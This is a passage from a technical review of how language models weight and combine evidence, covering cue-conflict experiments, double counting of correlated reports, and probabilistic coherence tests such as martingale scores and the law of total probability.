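The variances are 1 and 4, so their inverses are 1 and 0.25, and dividing each inverse by their sum gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the careful person reads 100 cm and the rough one 105 cm, the best estimate is 101 cm. Its standard deviation is 0.89 cm, slightly lower than the 1 cm of the careful measurement alone. When the errors follow a normal distribution and all depths are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate.

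If both people read 100 cm, any pair of weights gives 100 cm, so the weights can't be inferred from the answer. A cue-conflict experiment therefore sets the two cues slightly apart. With readings of 100 and 105 cm, an answer of 101 implies a weight of 0.2 on the rough measurement, and an answer of 102.5 implies equal weights. The experimenter can then make one cue noisier and check whether its weight falls as the formula predicts. The gap has to be small because readings of 100 and 300 cm probably come from different pipes, and it may be right to discard one of them. The method works for any two cues about the same quantity.

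### Text and images that disagree

Ma and colleagues applied this approach to nine models in late 2025. Three of their tasks came in both text and image form: locating a marker on a line, judging the ratio of two lines, and estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. They measured how much each model's answers varied when it had only the text and when it had only the image. Then they gave it both and compared its answers with three formulas for combining the two. The first formula gives text and image equal weight. The second uses the fixed weight that best fits the model's answers, so it describes what the model did. The third, which serves as the standard, weights each form by the inverse of the variance measured with that form alone.

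That standard has a weakness, because it would give full weight to a model that always answers "0.5", whose answers have no variance. The researchers therefore also calculated a version that first corrects the answers for systematic error. They measured efficiency by dividing the standard's error by the model's error, so a value below 1 means the model combined the cues worse than the formula would have.

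A separate measure, the Bayesian Consistency Score, tests whether a model's weights change in the right direction. When people judge the lengths of lines, their answers drift towards the middle of the range they have seen, as though they averaged each new line with a prior expectation. The researchers fitted the same kind of average to the models' answers. They made five changes that should increase the weight of the prior: two kinds of added instruction, two kinds of blur, and a longer history of earlier trials. A change scores 0 if the prior's weight exceeds 0.9, since the model is then nearly ignoring the line it is shown. Otherwise, it scores +1 if the prior's weight rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. Over three tasks, the total ranges from −15 to 15. Because the score counts only direction, a model that adjusts by a hundredth of the correct amount can score as high as one that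 adjusts perfectly.

More accurate models generally showed more Bayesian behaviour, but GPT-5 Mini was a partial exception. It answered perfectly from text but combined text and images inefficiently. Because its text answers were so good, the formula would put almost all the weight on the text, and ignoring the image would have been nearly right. The low efficiency therefore suggests that the image made its answers worse. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, did best with both cues on all three tasks. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers could switch off reasoning in every model except GPT-5 Mini. They attribute its near-perfect text result on the winding paths to the reasoning that remained.

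*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports cue-conflict experiments on six models that take text and images. The models gave more weight to the more reliable cue, but as reliability varied, they changed the weights only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. If the ideal observer would cut a cue's weight by 0.5, a model at the bottom of that range would cut it by about 0.06.

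They also tested programs that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one such program followed it in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, the same program never followed the instruction when it was swapped for a different one. A single program trained on both kinds of scene behaved almost identically (98% and 0%), so it could follow instructions but had learned to disregard them where the layout made them redundant. A program from another family followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time. The inverse-variance rule does not predict this behaviour, since a redundant cue is still reliable and should keep its weight.

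### What a correlated report is worth

The inverse-variance rule also assumes independent errors. Suppose $k$ measurements have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}$$

An average of $n$ independent measurements has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that the $k$ correlated ones are worth:

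$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even when the correlation $\rho$ between reports is modest, no number of them can provide more information than $1/\rho$ independent reports. When $\rho$ is 0.3, a hundred reports provide less information than four independent ones.

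Bara (2026) notes in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that the formula is exact for normally distributed errors with equal variances and equal correlations. Bara had language-model agents report on synthetic documents, then combined their reports with a statistical method that treated them as independent. With one report, the resulting range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because each extra report narrowed the range while adding little new information. The agents also tended to misread a document in the same way. Their reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72, which makes 32 readings equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and rereading cannot remove an error in the document itself. The double counting happened in the statistical method that combined the reports, but a language model that reads the same 32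 reports faces the same problem.

A model can't always tell from the reports alone which ones share a source. A log entry of "low pressure" looks the same whether the clerk copied the gauge's reading or read a second gauge. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that text alone always reveals which reports belong together only if no two situations with different groupings can produce the same text. Similarity between reports is an unreliable sign of a shared source. Bara varied the reports' wording and sources separately and tested a program that merges similar reports. The program's estimate of the number of sources changed by 1.4 in response to the wording, but by only 0.04 in response to a fourfold change in the true number.

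### Six reports from two sources

To measure double counting exactly, an experimenter has to set how dependent the reports are and tell the model. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) does this with small invented worlds. Each world has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%. Each of two sources holds a view of the fact and issues three reports, which may garble that view. A single report is right 65% of the time in every world.

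The experiment varies the dependence, δ, which is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At δ = 0, the sources always know the truth and all errors come from garbling, so the reports are independent even though three of them come from the same source. At δ = 1, no report is garbled, so all three repeat whatever the source believes.

The table gives the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, where one independent report has a weight of 1. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The last column applies these weights to a case with a 50% prior in which all six reports are "yes".

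| δ | Source is right | Report garbles it | Worth of three agreeing reports | Posterior after six "yes" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.000 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.000 | 77.5% |

The formula for normal errors gives 1.875 and 1.364 at the two middle levels, which is slightly too high for yes-or-no reports. At δ = 0.3, the second agreeing report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds about a sixth as much. If a source's reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report at any level of dependence.

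The researchers gave four commercial models 2,976 of these worlds, 744 at each level of dependence. The prompt stated the prior, how the reports came about, every relevant probability and the source of each report, so a wrong answer could only come from combining the evidence badly. At low reasoning effort, all but two of Claude Opus 5.5's answers and all but one of GPT-6.1 Sol's were within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact posterior.

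The two models that ran without extended reasoning did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level, weighting an agreeing source at about 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 reports when the exact values were 3.0, 1.7, 1.3 and 1.0. GPT-6 Luna mostly undercounted, and repeated the stated prior in more than half of its answers. Of two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B treated three repetitions of one source's view as worth 3.4 reports, and Gemma 3 27B treated them as worth 5.5. These weights are approximate because they come from fitting a simple formula to the answers, and the fit was loose for Haiku and Luna.

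In another test, the researchers replaced one report with a new report from the same source, a word-for-word copy of an existing report, or a paraphrase of one. Opus and Sol gave new reports exactly the right weight and treated copies and paraphrases alike, so they relied on each report's stated origin rather than its wording.

These results depend on the models having the exact probabilities. With them, Opus and Sol each matched the full-information posterior in all 998 worlds. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched it in 319 worlds and Sol in 435. The answers that differed aren't necessarily mistakes, since the models no longer had the information used to calculate the posterior.

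### Why counting each source once can hurt

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as 65% reliable. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's probability and the exact posterior. An answer "matched the rule" if it was within 0.001 of the probability the instruction implied.

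| Model | Answers matching the rule at δ = 0 (of 744) | Error without instruction, δ = 0 | Error with instruction, δ = 0 | Reduction in error, δ = 0 | Reduction in error, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

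Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly at δ = 0, and their answers got worse because the instruction was wrong for those worlds: all six reports were independent, and the rule discards four of them. When all six reports are "yes" and the prior is 50%, a model that had correctly answered 97.6% drops to 77.5%. At δ = 1, the later reports add nothing, so the rule is exact and following it doesn't make the answers less accurate.

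Luna improved at δ = 0 because its answers without the instruction were less accurate than the rule's. In the same example, a model that repeats the prior answers 50%. If the instruction leads it to answer 65%, it hasn't followed the rule, but it is closer to the correct answer of 97.6%. Luna almost never carried out the rule. Of its 165 matching answers, 164 came from worlds where the rule gives back the prior, and it matched in only 1 of the other 415 worlds. Following the rule every time would have cut its error further, from 0.079 to 0.044. The experiment doesn't show why an instruction to discard evidence made Luna use more of it.

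Haiku followed the instruction in 727 and 729 of 744 worlds at the two ends of the scale, but the instruction hurt it at one end and helped it at the other. Checking only whether Haiku followed the instruction would not have revealed this difference. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which explained that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error at δ = 1 by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the blunt instruction.

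The study was preregistered, but these comparisons of individual models were descriptive and not among its two main tests. In one of those tests, the four models' weights responded on average to the level of dependence, mainly because of Opus and Sol. The other showed no sign that grouping the reports under source headings helped more at full dependence than at none.

### Copies, rewordings and record boundaries

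Real text seldom states how dependent its sources are, although dependence is common. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, after showing them one or more invented news reports. The figures are the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

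| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies with a note that they are one source | Three rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 74 | 34 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21 | 90 | 62 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 0 | 100 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected when the reports are their only evidence. The test therefore measures how persuasive copies are, and three copies should persuade no more than one. Three copies persuaded the two small models far more than one did, and a note that all three reports came from one source made no significant difference. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since three copies from the same outlet had no effect on it. Neither model simply counted reports, because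 ten copies persuaded both less than three did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but it accepted none of the claims. A model that counted the three copies as one report should have accepted about 64%. The forced choice between true and false explains part of this apparent overcorrection. When Pro could also answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of claims when given a single report and none when given the note, which is much closer to consistent behaviour.

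Removing copies before the model sees them works better than adding a note, at least for small models. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of real articles. Phi-4 accepted more than half of the copied claims without a filter, but only 9% when it was shown one report from each group of detected copies. Even with the filter, it accepted 34% when the copies were reworded and padded with invented details, which made them harder to detect.

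Language models can give the same text more or less weight depending on how it is divided into records. Liu and colleagues took 160 words from a single document and presented them to four small models either as one record or as four. Splitting the text made the answer it supported 10 to 33 percentage points more probable. Merging text from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. Four records also have more headers and labels than one, so the researchers repeated the test with headers, labels and total length held equal. The effect kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, and in four of them it could have been zero.

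An experiment with invented product reviews gave less consistent results. In three models, four reports that restated a single marketing brief had more influence when split into separate records, but in Mistral-7B they had less. Merging four independent reports reduced their influence in three models but raised it by 4 points in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B result shows that an average cue weight can fail to describe any of the prompts behind it. The 4-point increase is the average of a 41-point drop in probability with the reports in one order and a 50-point rise with the order reversed.

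Warnings about shared sources may also weaken evidence that isn't shared. Shao and colleagues cite a result from *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which statements about where documents came from reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. In natural logarithms, that divides the odds by at most about 1.13. The reduction is small, but it means that evidence is discounted when it should count in full, as also happens with the count-once instruction at δ = 0.

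### Recognising a shared source and acting on it

A model may overcount copies because it doesn't detect that they share a source, or because it detects this but doesn't adjust. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, distinguished these causes by asking 13 models about the same scenarios in different ways. In one kind of scenario, two sources disagree, and one has been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports, the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the two sources' records.

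Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no average effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and switched its choice every time the records were swapped. If we take the past rates at face value and nothing else favours either claim, the better source's claim has a probability of 87.5%, so anyone who picks the more probable claim should also switch when the records are swapped.

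The same study varied whether reports had a shared origin. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of choices for a claim by 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same record changed it by 6. When the second speaker had a separate record, the share changed by a further 59 points. This pattern is roughly right, but the model almost entirely ignored the sources' track records, which it recognised just as easily as shared origins.

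Changing the prompt could make a model use a cue it had neglected. Restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping the track records in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. Without the rule, laying the facts out as a structured record had no clear effect beyond that of restating them. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rule had almost no effect on how much weight the model gave track records, but it increased the weight given to shared origins.

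Zhang and colleagues recorded choices, not probabilities, so their figures are a limited measure of how much weight models give to evidence. A model whose confidence in a claim falls from 90% to 60% still chooses that claim, which produces an effect of zero, while a fall from 51% to 49% changes the choice and can produce an effect of 100 points. This may be why independence appeared to matter so little to GPT-6 Sol in one part of the study (0.7 points) and so much in another (42 points).

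### What the answers can't reveal about the process

Different processes can produce the same weights. With readings of 100 and 105 cm, a model that always blends them at 0.8 and 0.2 answers 101. A model that copies the first reading four times out of five and the second otherwise also averages 101, but it never combines them. The spread of individual answers distinguishes the two models. This distinction matters in practice because Xie and Alanwar found that many of the answers in their experiments were copied from the text.

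Different methods can also produce the same answers. A model that discounts two reports because they share a source gives the same numbers as one that learned to discount the second of any two similar reports, unless the test includes similar reports from separate sources. Opus and Sol passed a test that included such reports. But their answers would be the same whether they summed over the sources' possible views, as the exact calculation does, or used a shortcut that agrees with it in worlds with two sources and three reports each.

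Nor does a cue's weight show whether the model's written reasoning will mention the cue.

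## Consistency tests that need no correct answer

Nobody can calculate the correct probability that a bill will pass by March or that a claim in a news report is true. But an auditor can ask a model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, because probability theory dictates how the probabilities must relate to each other even when it doesn't determine any of them.

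### Comparing an update with the model's own likelihoods

A model that considers a pressure drop six times as probable with a leaking pipe should multiply its odds by 6 when it learns of a drop. Imran and colleagues turned this into a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two rival claims $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, they calculate two quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

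$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The expected update is the logarithm of the model's own likelihood ratio, and the observed update is the change in its log-odds. Under Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them over many cases.

The researchers had GPT-4o write the test material in ten categories, each with at least five rival claims, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories to place before the question. This gave 6,460 cases. They calculated every probability from the model's token probabilities, so the likelihood of a piece of evidence is the probability that the model writes that text after the claim. A separate copy of the model produced each prior, likelihood and posterior, so no answer could influence another. All the models tested were base models, which are trained to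 predict text but not further trained as assistants.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models had higher coefficients in almost every comparison. But a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. Suppose a model gives the three pipe cues ratios of 6, 2 and 0.5, but always moves its log-odds by exactly half the amount those ratios imply. Its coefficient is 1, but it ends at 38% instead of the 60% its ratios imply.

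The gradient, which is the slope of observed against expected updates, shows this problem. It would be 1 for an exact Bayesian. Even with Qwen's gradient of 0.48, a cue to which the model itself assigns a likelihood ratio of 6 multiplies its odds by only about 2.4 on average. Noise in the likelihoods may explain part of the shortfall, since it flattens the fitted line. The gradient was also lower for evidence that the model found less probable, and the researchers suspect that this helps explain why every model updated too little.

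Measuring the size of the errors has a different drawback, because a model that treats all evidence as irrelevant and never updates makes no error. Imran and colleagues suspect that error measures give confident models worse scores, and that this is why Fluri and colleagues saw no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Reporting the correlation and the gradient together avoids both problems, but these results may not extend to current assistants, which are much larger and have had further training.

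The comparison is also uninformative when the evidence is overwhelming. Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, so the models could pass without using their priors.

### Updates that break Bayes' rule and work better

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far a model's updates deviate from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. The approach builds on work by the econometrician Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 compared the amount of information that goes into an update with the amount that comes out. Bayes' rule loses none. For any other rule, the loss in Zellner's framework is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ProteinWorld experiments with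 the two distributions swapped:

$$D = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$$

This time $p$ is the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. If these imply a 60% chance of a leak, an answer of 60% has a loss of 0, 80% has a loss of 0.09, and 20% has a loss of 0.33. As *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out, this kind of loss measures coherence with the prior and likelihoods, not closeness to the truth.

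Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, meaning that the priors or likelihoods in the calculation are wrong.

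This can happen in the example of the clerk who copies the gauge. Suppose a model gives the log entry a ratio of 2, but has also learned from many similar cases that logs tend to repeat gauges. Its direct answer is 43%, which is correct. An exact calculation from its stated ratios gives 60%, which is wrong. Yet the direct answer has a loss of 0.06, while the calculated one has a loss of 0.

A system that asks a model for priors and likelihoods and then does the arithmetic itself can therefore discard knowledge that those numbers leave out. The model's beliefs may be sound and the readout misspecified, because likelihoods may be harder to state than final answers. Better task performance can't show whether the fault is in the beliefs or the readout.

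Direct answers can lose information too. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system for automated scientific discovery, asks a model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment. In one diagnostic example, the model started with a strong prior, but when it read the new evidence and answered directly, its belief fell to 0.51, as though it had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by formula gave 0.74. The example shows that the direct answer neglected the prior, but it doesn't show which number was closer to the truth.

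### Today's belief as the average of tomorrow's

The martingale property concerns beliefs over time and doesn't require the model to state any likelihoods. Before checking the gauge, the water company thinks the pipe has a 20% chance of leaking. The gauge shows a drop for 60% of leaking pipes and 10% of sound ones, so the company should expect a drop with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%. A drop would raise its belief in a leak to 60%, and a normal reading would lower it to 10%. Weighted by the probability of each reading, these average 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, the same as the company's original belief.

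If a model's estimate would be 70% after a drop and 15% after a normal reading, and the average of the two, weighted by the probability it gives each reading, is 26%, then its estimate before the reading should also be 26%. An estimate of 20% is inconsistent with its other answers.

An early test, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reported violations of this property in three experiments. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for violations in written reasoning. They took a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning and fitted a line across many questions:

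$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\,b_{\text{before}} + \text{constant} + \text{error}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, a pattern the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, the average upward change is 6 points greater for a belief of 80% than for a belief of 20%. The score does not detect a model that raises every belief by the same amount, because that changes the line's constant but not its slope.

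The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. They ran each model without a system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to keep its initial view.

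Of the 54 combinations with a chain of thought, 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the effect may add up over a long chain. The overall average was 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

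All three negative scores with a chain of thought came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to keep its initial view. That prompt should have raised the score, so the measure doesn't always behave as expected.

GPT-4o estimated the beliefs by reading each reasoning step and rating how confident the text was from 0 to 1; the models did not state their beliefs directly. Its ratings correlated at 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's over almost 25,000 samples, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems. These correlations show that the judges rank texts similarly, but the judges may all share a bias. If reasoning tends to open with cautious phrases and close with firm ones, a judge could rate confidence as growing when only the style has changed, which would produce a positive score. Random errors in rating the first belief would lower the score, so noise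 can't explain the result.

A positive Martingale Score can also come from sound reasoning. Suppose a model's initial estimates are too close to 50%, at 70% where 80% would be right and 30% where 20% would be right. Careful reasoning would then move them away from 50% and make them more accurate. The forecasting results from He and colleagues don't fit this explanation well, because more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For forecasts with a chain of thought, their fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

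The link comes from comparing set-ups, so it does not establish that entrenchment causes the errors. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to use as a standard.

Entrenchment isn't universal either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the Martingale Score to reasoning models that were optimising experiments, and found no entrenchment. These models seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief at the first step. The results may differ because these models received new experimental data, while He and colleagues studied models reasoning without looking for external evidence.

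The biochemical study also used a second statistic, excess movement, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. In its standard form, movement is the squared change in belief, and the uncertainty of a belief $p$ is $p(1-p)$. For the gauge, the expected movement is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and falls to 0.12 on average, a drop of 0.04. For any Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A model whose beliefs swing widely without becoming more certain has excess movement, even if its average belief does not change.

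### Answering the same question again and again

*From Drift to Coherence* applies the martingale property to a case with no new evidence. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly in one reply, one letter per line. Each model could read its earlier letters, but they added no information about the question, so its average probability for each option should have been the same on every line.

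In the example the paper examines most closely, Llama's averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, since changes on individual runs can cancel out. The researchers reduced the drift by starting the list with five "seed" answers that the model had given in separate, ordinary runs. Training the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones reduced the drift further.

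The repeated format may have caused some of the drift. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked normally, 50% when it had to keep answering, and 78% again with five seed answers. Drift measured this way may not occur when someone asks a question once.

### Asking for the whole and for its parts

Coherence also applies to separate questions about a single moment. The law of total probability states that the probability of an event equals its probability in each possible situation, weighted by how probable each situation is:

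$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models on situations they had to infer from records. In one item, several sources report on whether an invented textile plant will close, and one newspaper says it won't. Each source is either careful or careless. Given the records, the correct probability that this newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

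Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and measured the gap in log-odds between the model's direct answer and the one implied by its answers for the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Every item also had an exact correct answer, which the coherence test did not use but which allowed coherence to be compared with accuracy.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer | Parts closer to the truth than direct answer |
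|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 | 44% |

The persistent gap estimates the gap that remains after removing differences due to wording, based on a subset of items that Potash asked in three ways. It can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large gaps. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values, so asking several times and averaging should reduce its inconsistency. Gemini's inconsistencies tend to remain when questions are reworded. The estimates use only 57 items, and the persistent gap was clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek,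 Gemini and Haiku.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and the gap was no smaller when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another wording did. Difficulty mattered more than length. No model's average gap exceeded 0.055 on artificial items that stated every number, but the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku on multi-step claims with only verbal descriptions such as "almost always correct".

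In every model, answers with large gaps were also less accurate. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. When DeepSeek was asked what share of batteries would keep their capacity if all were charged slowly, its direct answer was 67.35%, the exact rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its parts implied the correct answer, 60.5%. But for every model, the parts were closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of the cases.

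Asking the questions in separate conversations makes this test harder to pass. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that beliefs from different conversations often violated the rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, where they could see their earlier answers.

How a probability is read from a model can also create incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that language models break simple rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. On 480 pairs, Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off missed the correct sum by an average of 0.293 using its token probabilities, but by 0.122 when it stated a number. With token probabilities, it answered "no" to both statements in 196 pairs. Jev,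 a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text, missed by 0.064.

### Beliefs after the conversation has moved on

Each sentence in a chain of thought extends the context, and a reader who treats the chain as a record of reasoning assumes that the model's belief changes in step with it. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, compare a model's beliefs before and after the context grows. Most consistency tests use questions with one right answer, so a model can look inconsistent because it can't solve the problem. The researchers instead wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct. This removes the effect of problem-solving ability and helps separate reasoning failures from biases such as a preference for particular options.

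Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but models with this training also made more logical errors. The researchers conclude that consistent beliefs and text that looks consistent are not necessarily linked.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem with 20 Questions. The model must secretly pick an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. It might start with an owl and drift to a bat without contradicting itself, since both fly and hunt at night. The paper calls this implicit inconsistency and tracks it by measuring the model's probability distribution over the possible objects after each turn. A test that looks only for contradictions between answers would miss this drift. However, a model that writes nothing down may never have settled on one object at the start,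 in which case the drift isn't a change of mind.

### Coherent errors and useful incoherence

A model that treats every cue as irrelevant and gives each pipe a 20% chance of leaking satisfies all these rules, although its estimates contain no information about which pipes leak. Its estimates never drift, its probabilities add up, and its updates exactly match its own likelihoods.

Making a model more coherent doesn't reliably make it better calibrated. In *From Drift to Coherence*, using five seed answers reduced the drift but raised Llama's calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.127 to 0.197. Combining the seed answers with the additional training lowered the error to 0.067.

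Acting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. Li, He and Li give the example of a model that assigns 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to the same claim not being supported. Anyone who trusts both numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.30, gets back $1 and loses 30 cents either way.

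Even so, incoherent probabilities can be close to the truth. Suppose that 60% of pipes like this one leak, and a model gives 60% to "leaking" and 45% to "not leaking". Its probabilities sum to 105%, but they are much more useful than a coherent 20% and 80%. The squared errors on the two statements add up to about 0.48 on average for the incoherent pair and 0.80 for the coherent one.

For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Here, taking 2.5 points off each number gives the coherent set 57.5% and 42.5%, but the guaranteed improvement is only 0.00125. Larger gains require knowing which of the conflicting numbers to trust, and in Potash's results the more reliable number varied between models. When the gap was larger than 0.5, the figure implied by the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini,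 but in only 28% for Haiku. Always replacing direct answers with the implied figures would therefore make both models coherent, but it would tend to make Gemini more accurate and Haiku less accurate.

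## Accuracy on scientific evidence and forecasts

Real outcomes can help researchers decide which of a model's conflicting answers to trust, if they have many questions to average over. Outcomes also let researchers test models on laboratory results and news reports, where nobody knows the correct likelihood ratios.

### Scoring a probability against what happened

The usual measure is the Brier score:

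$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

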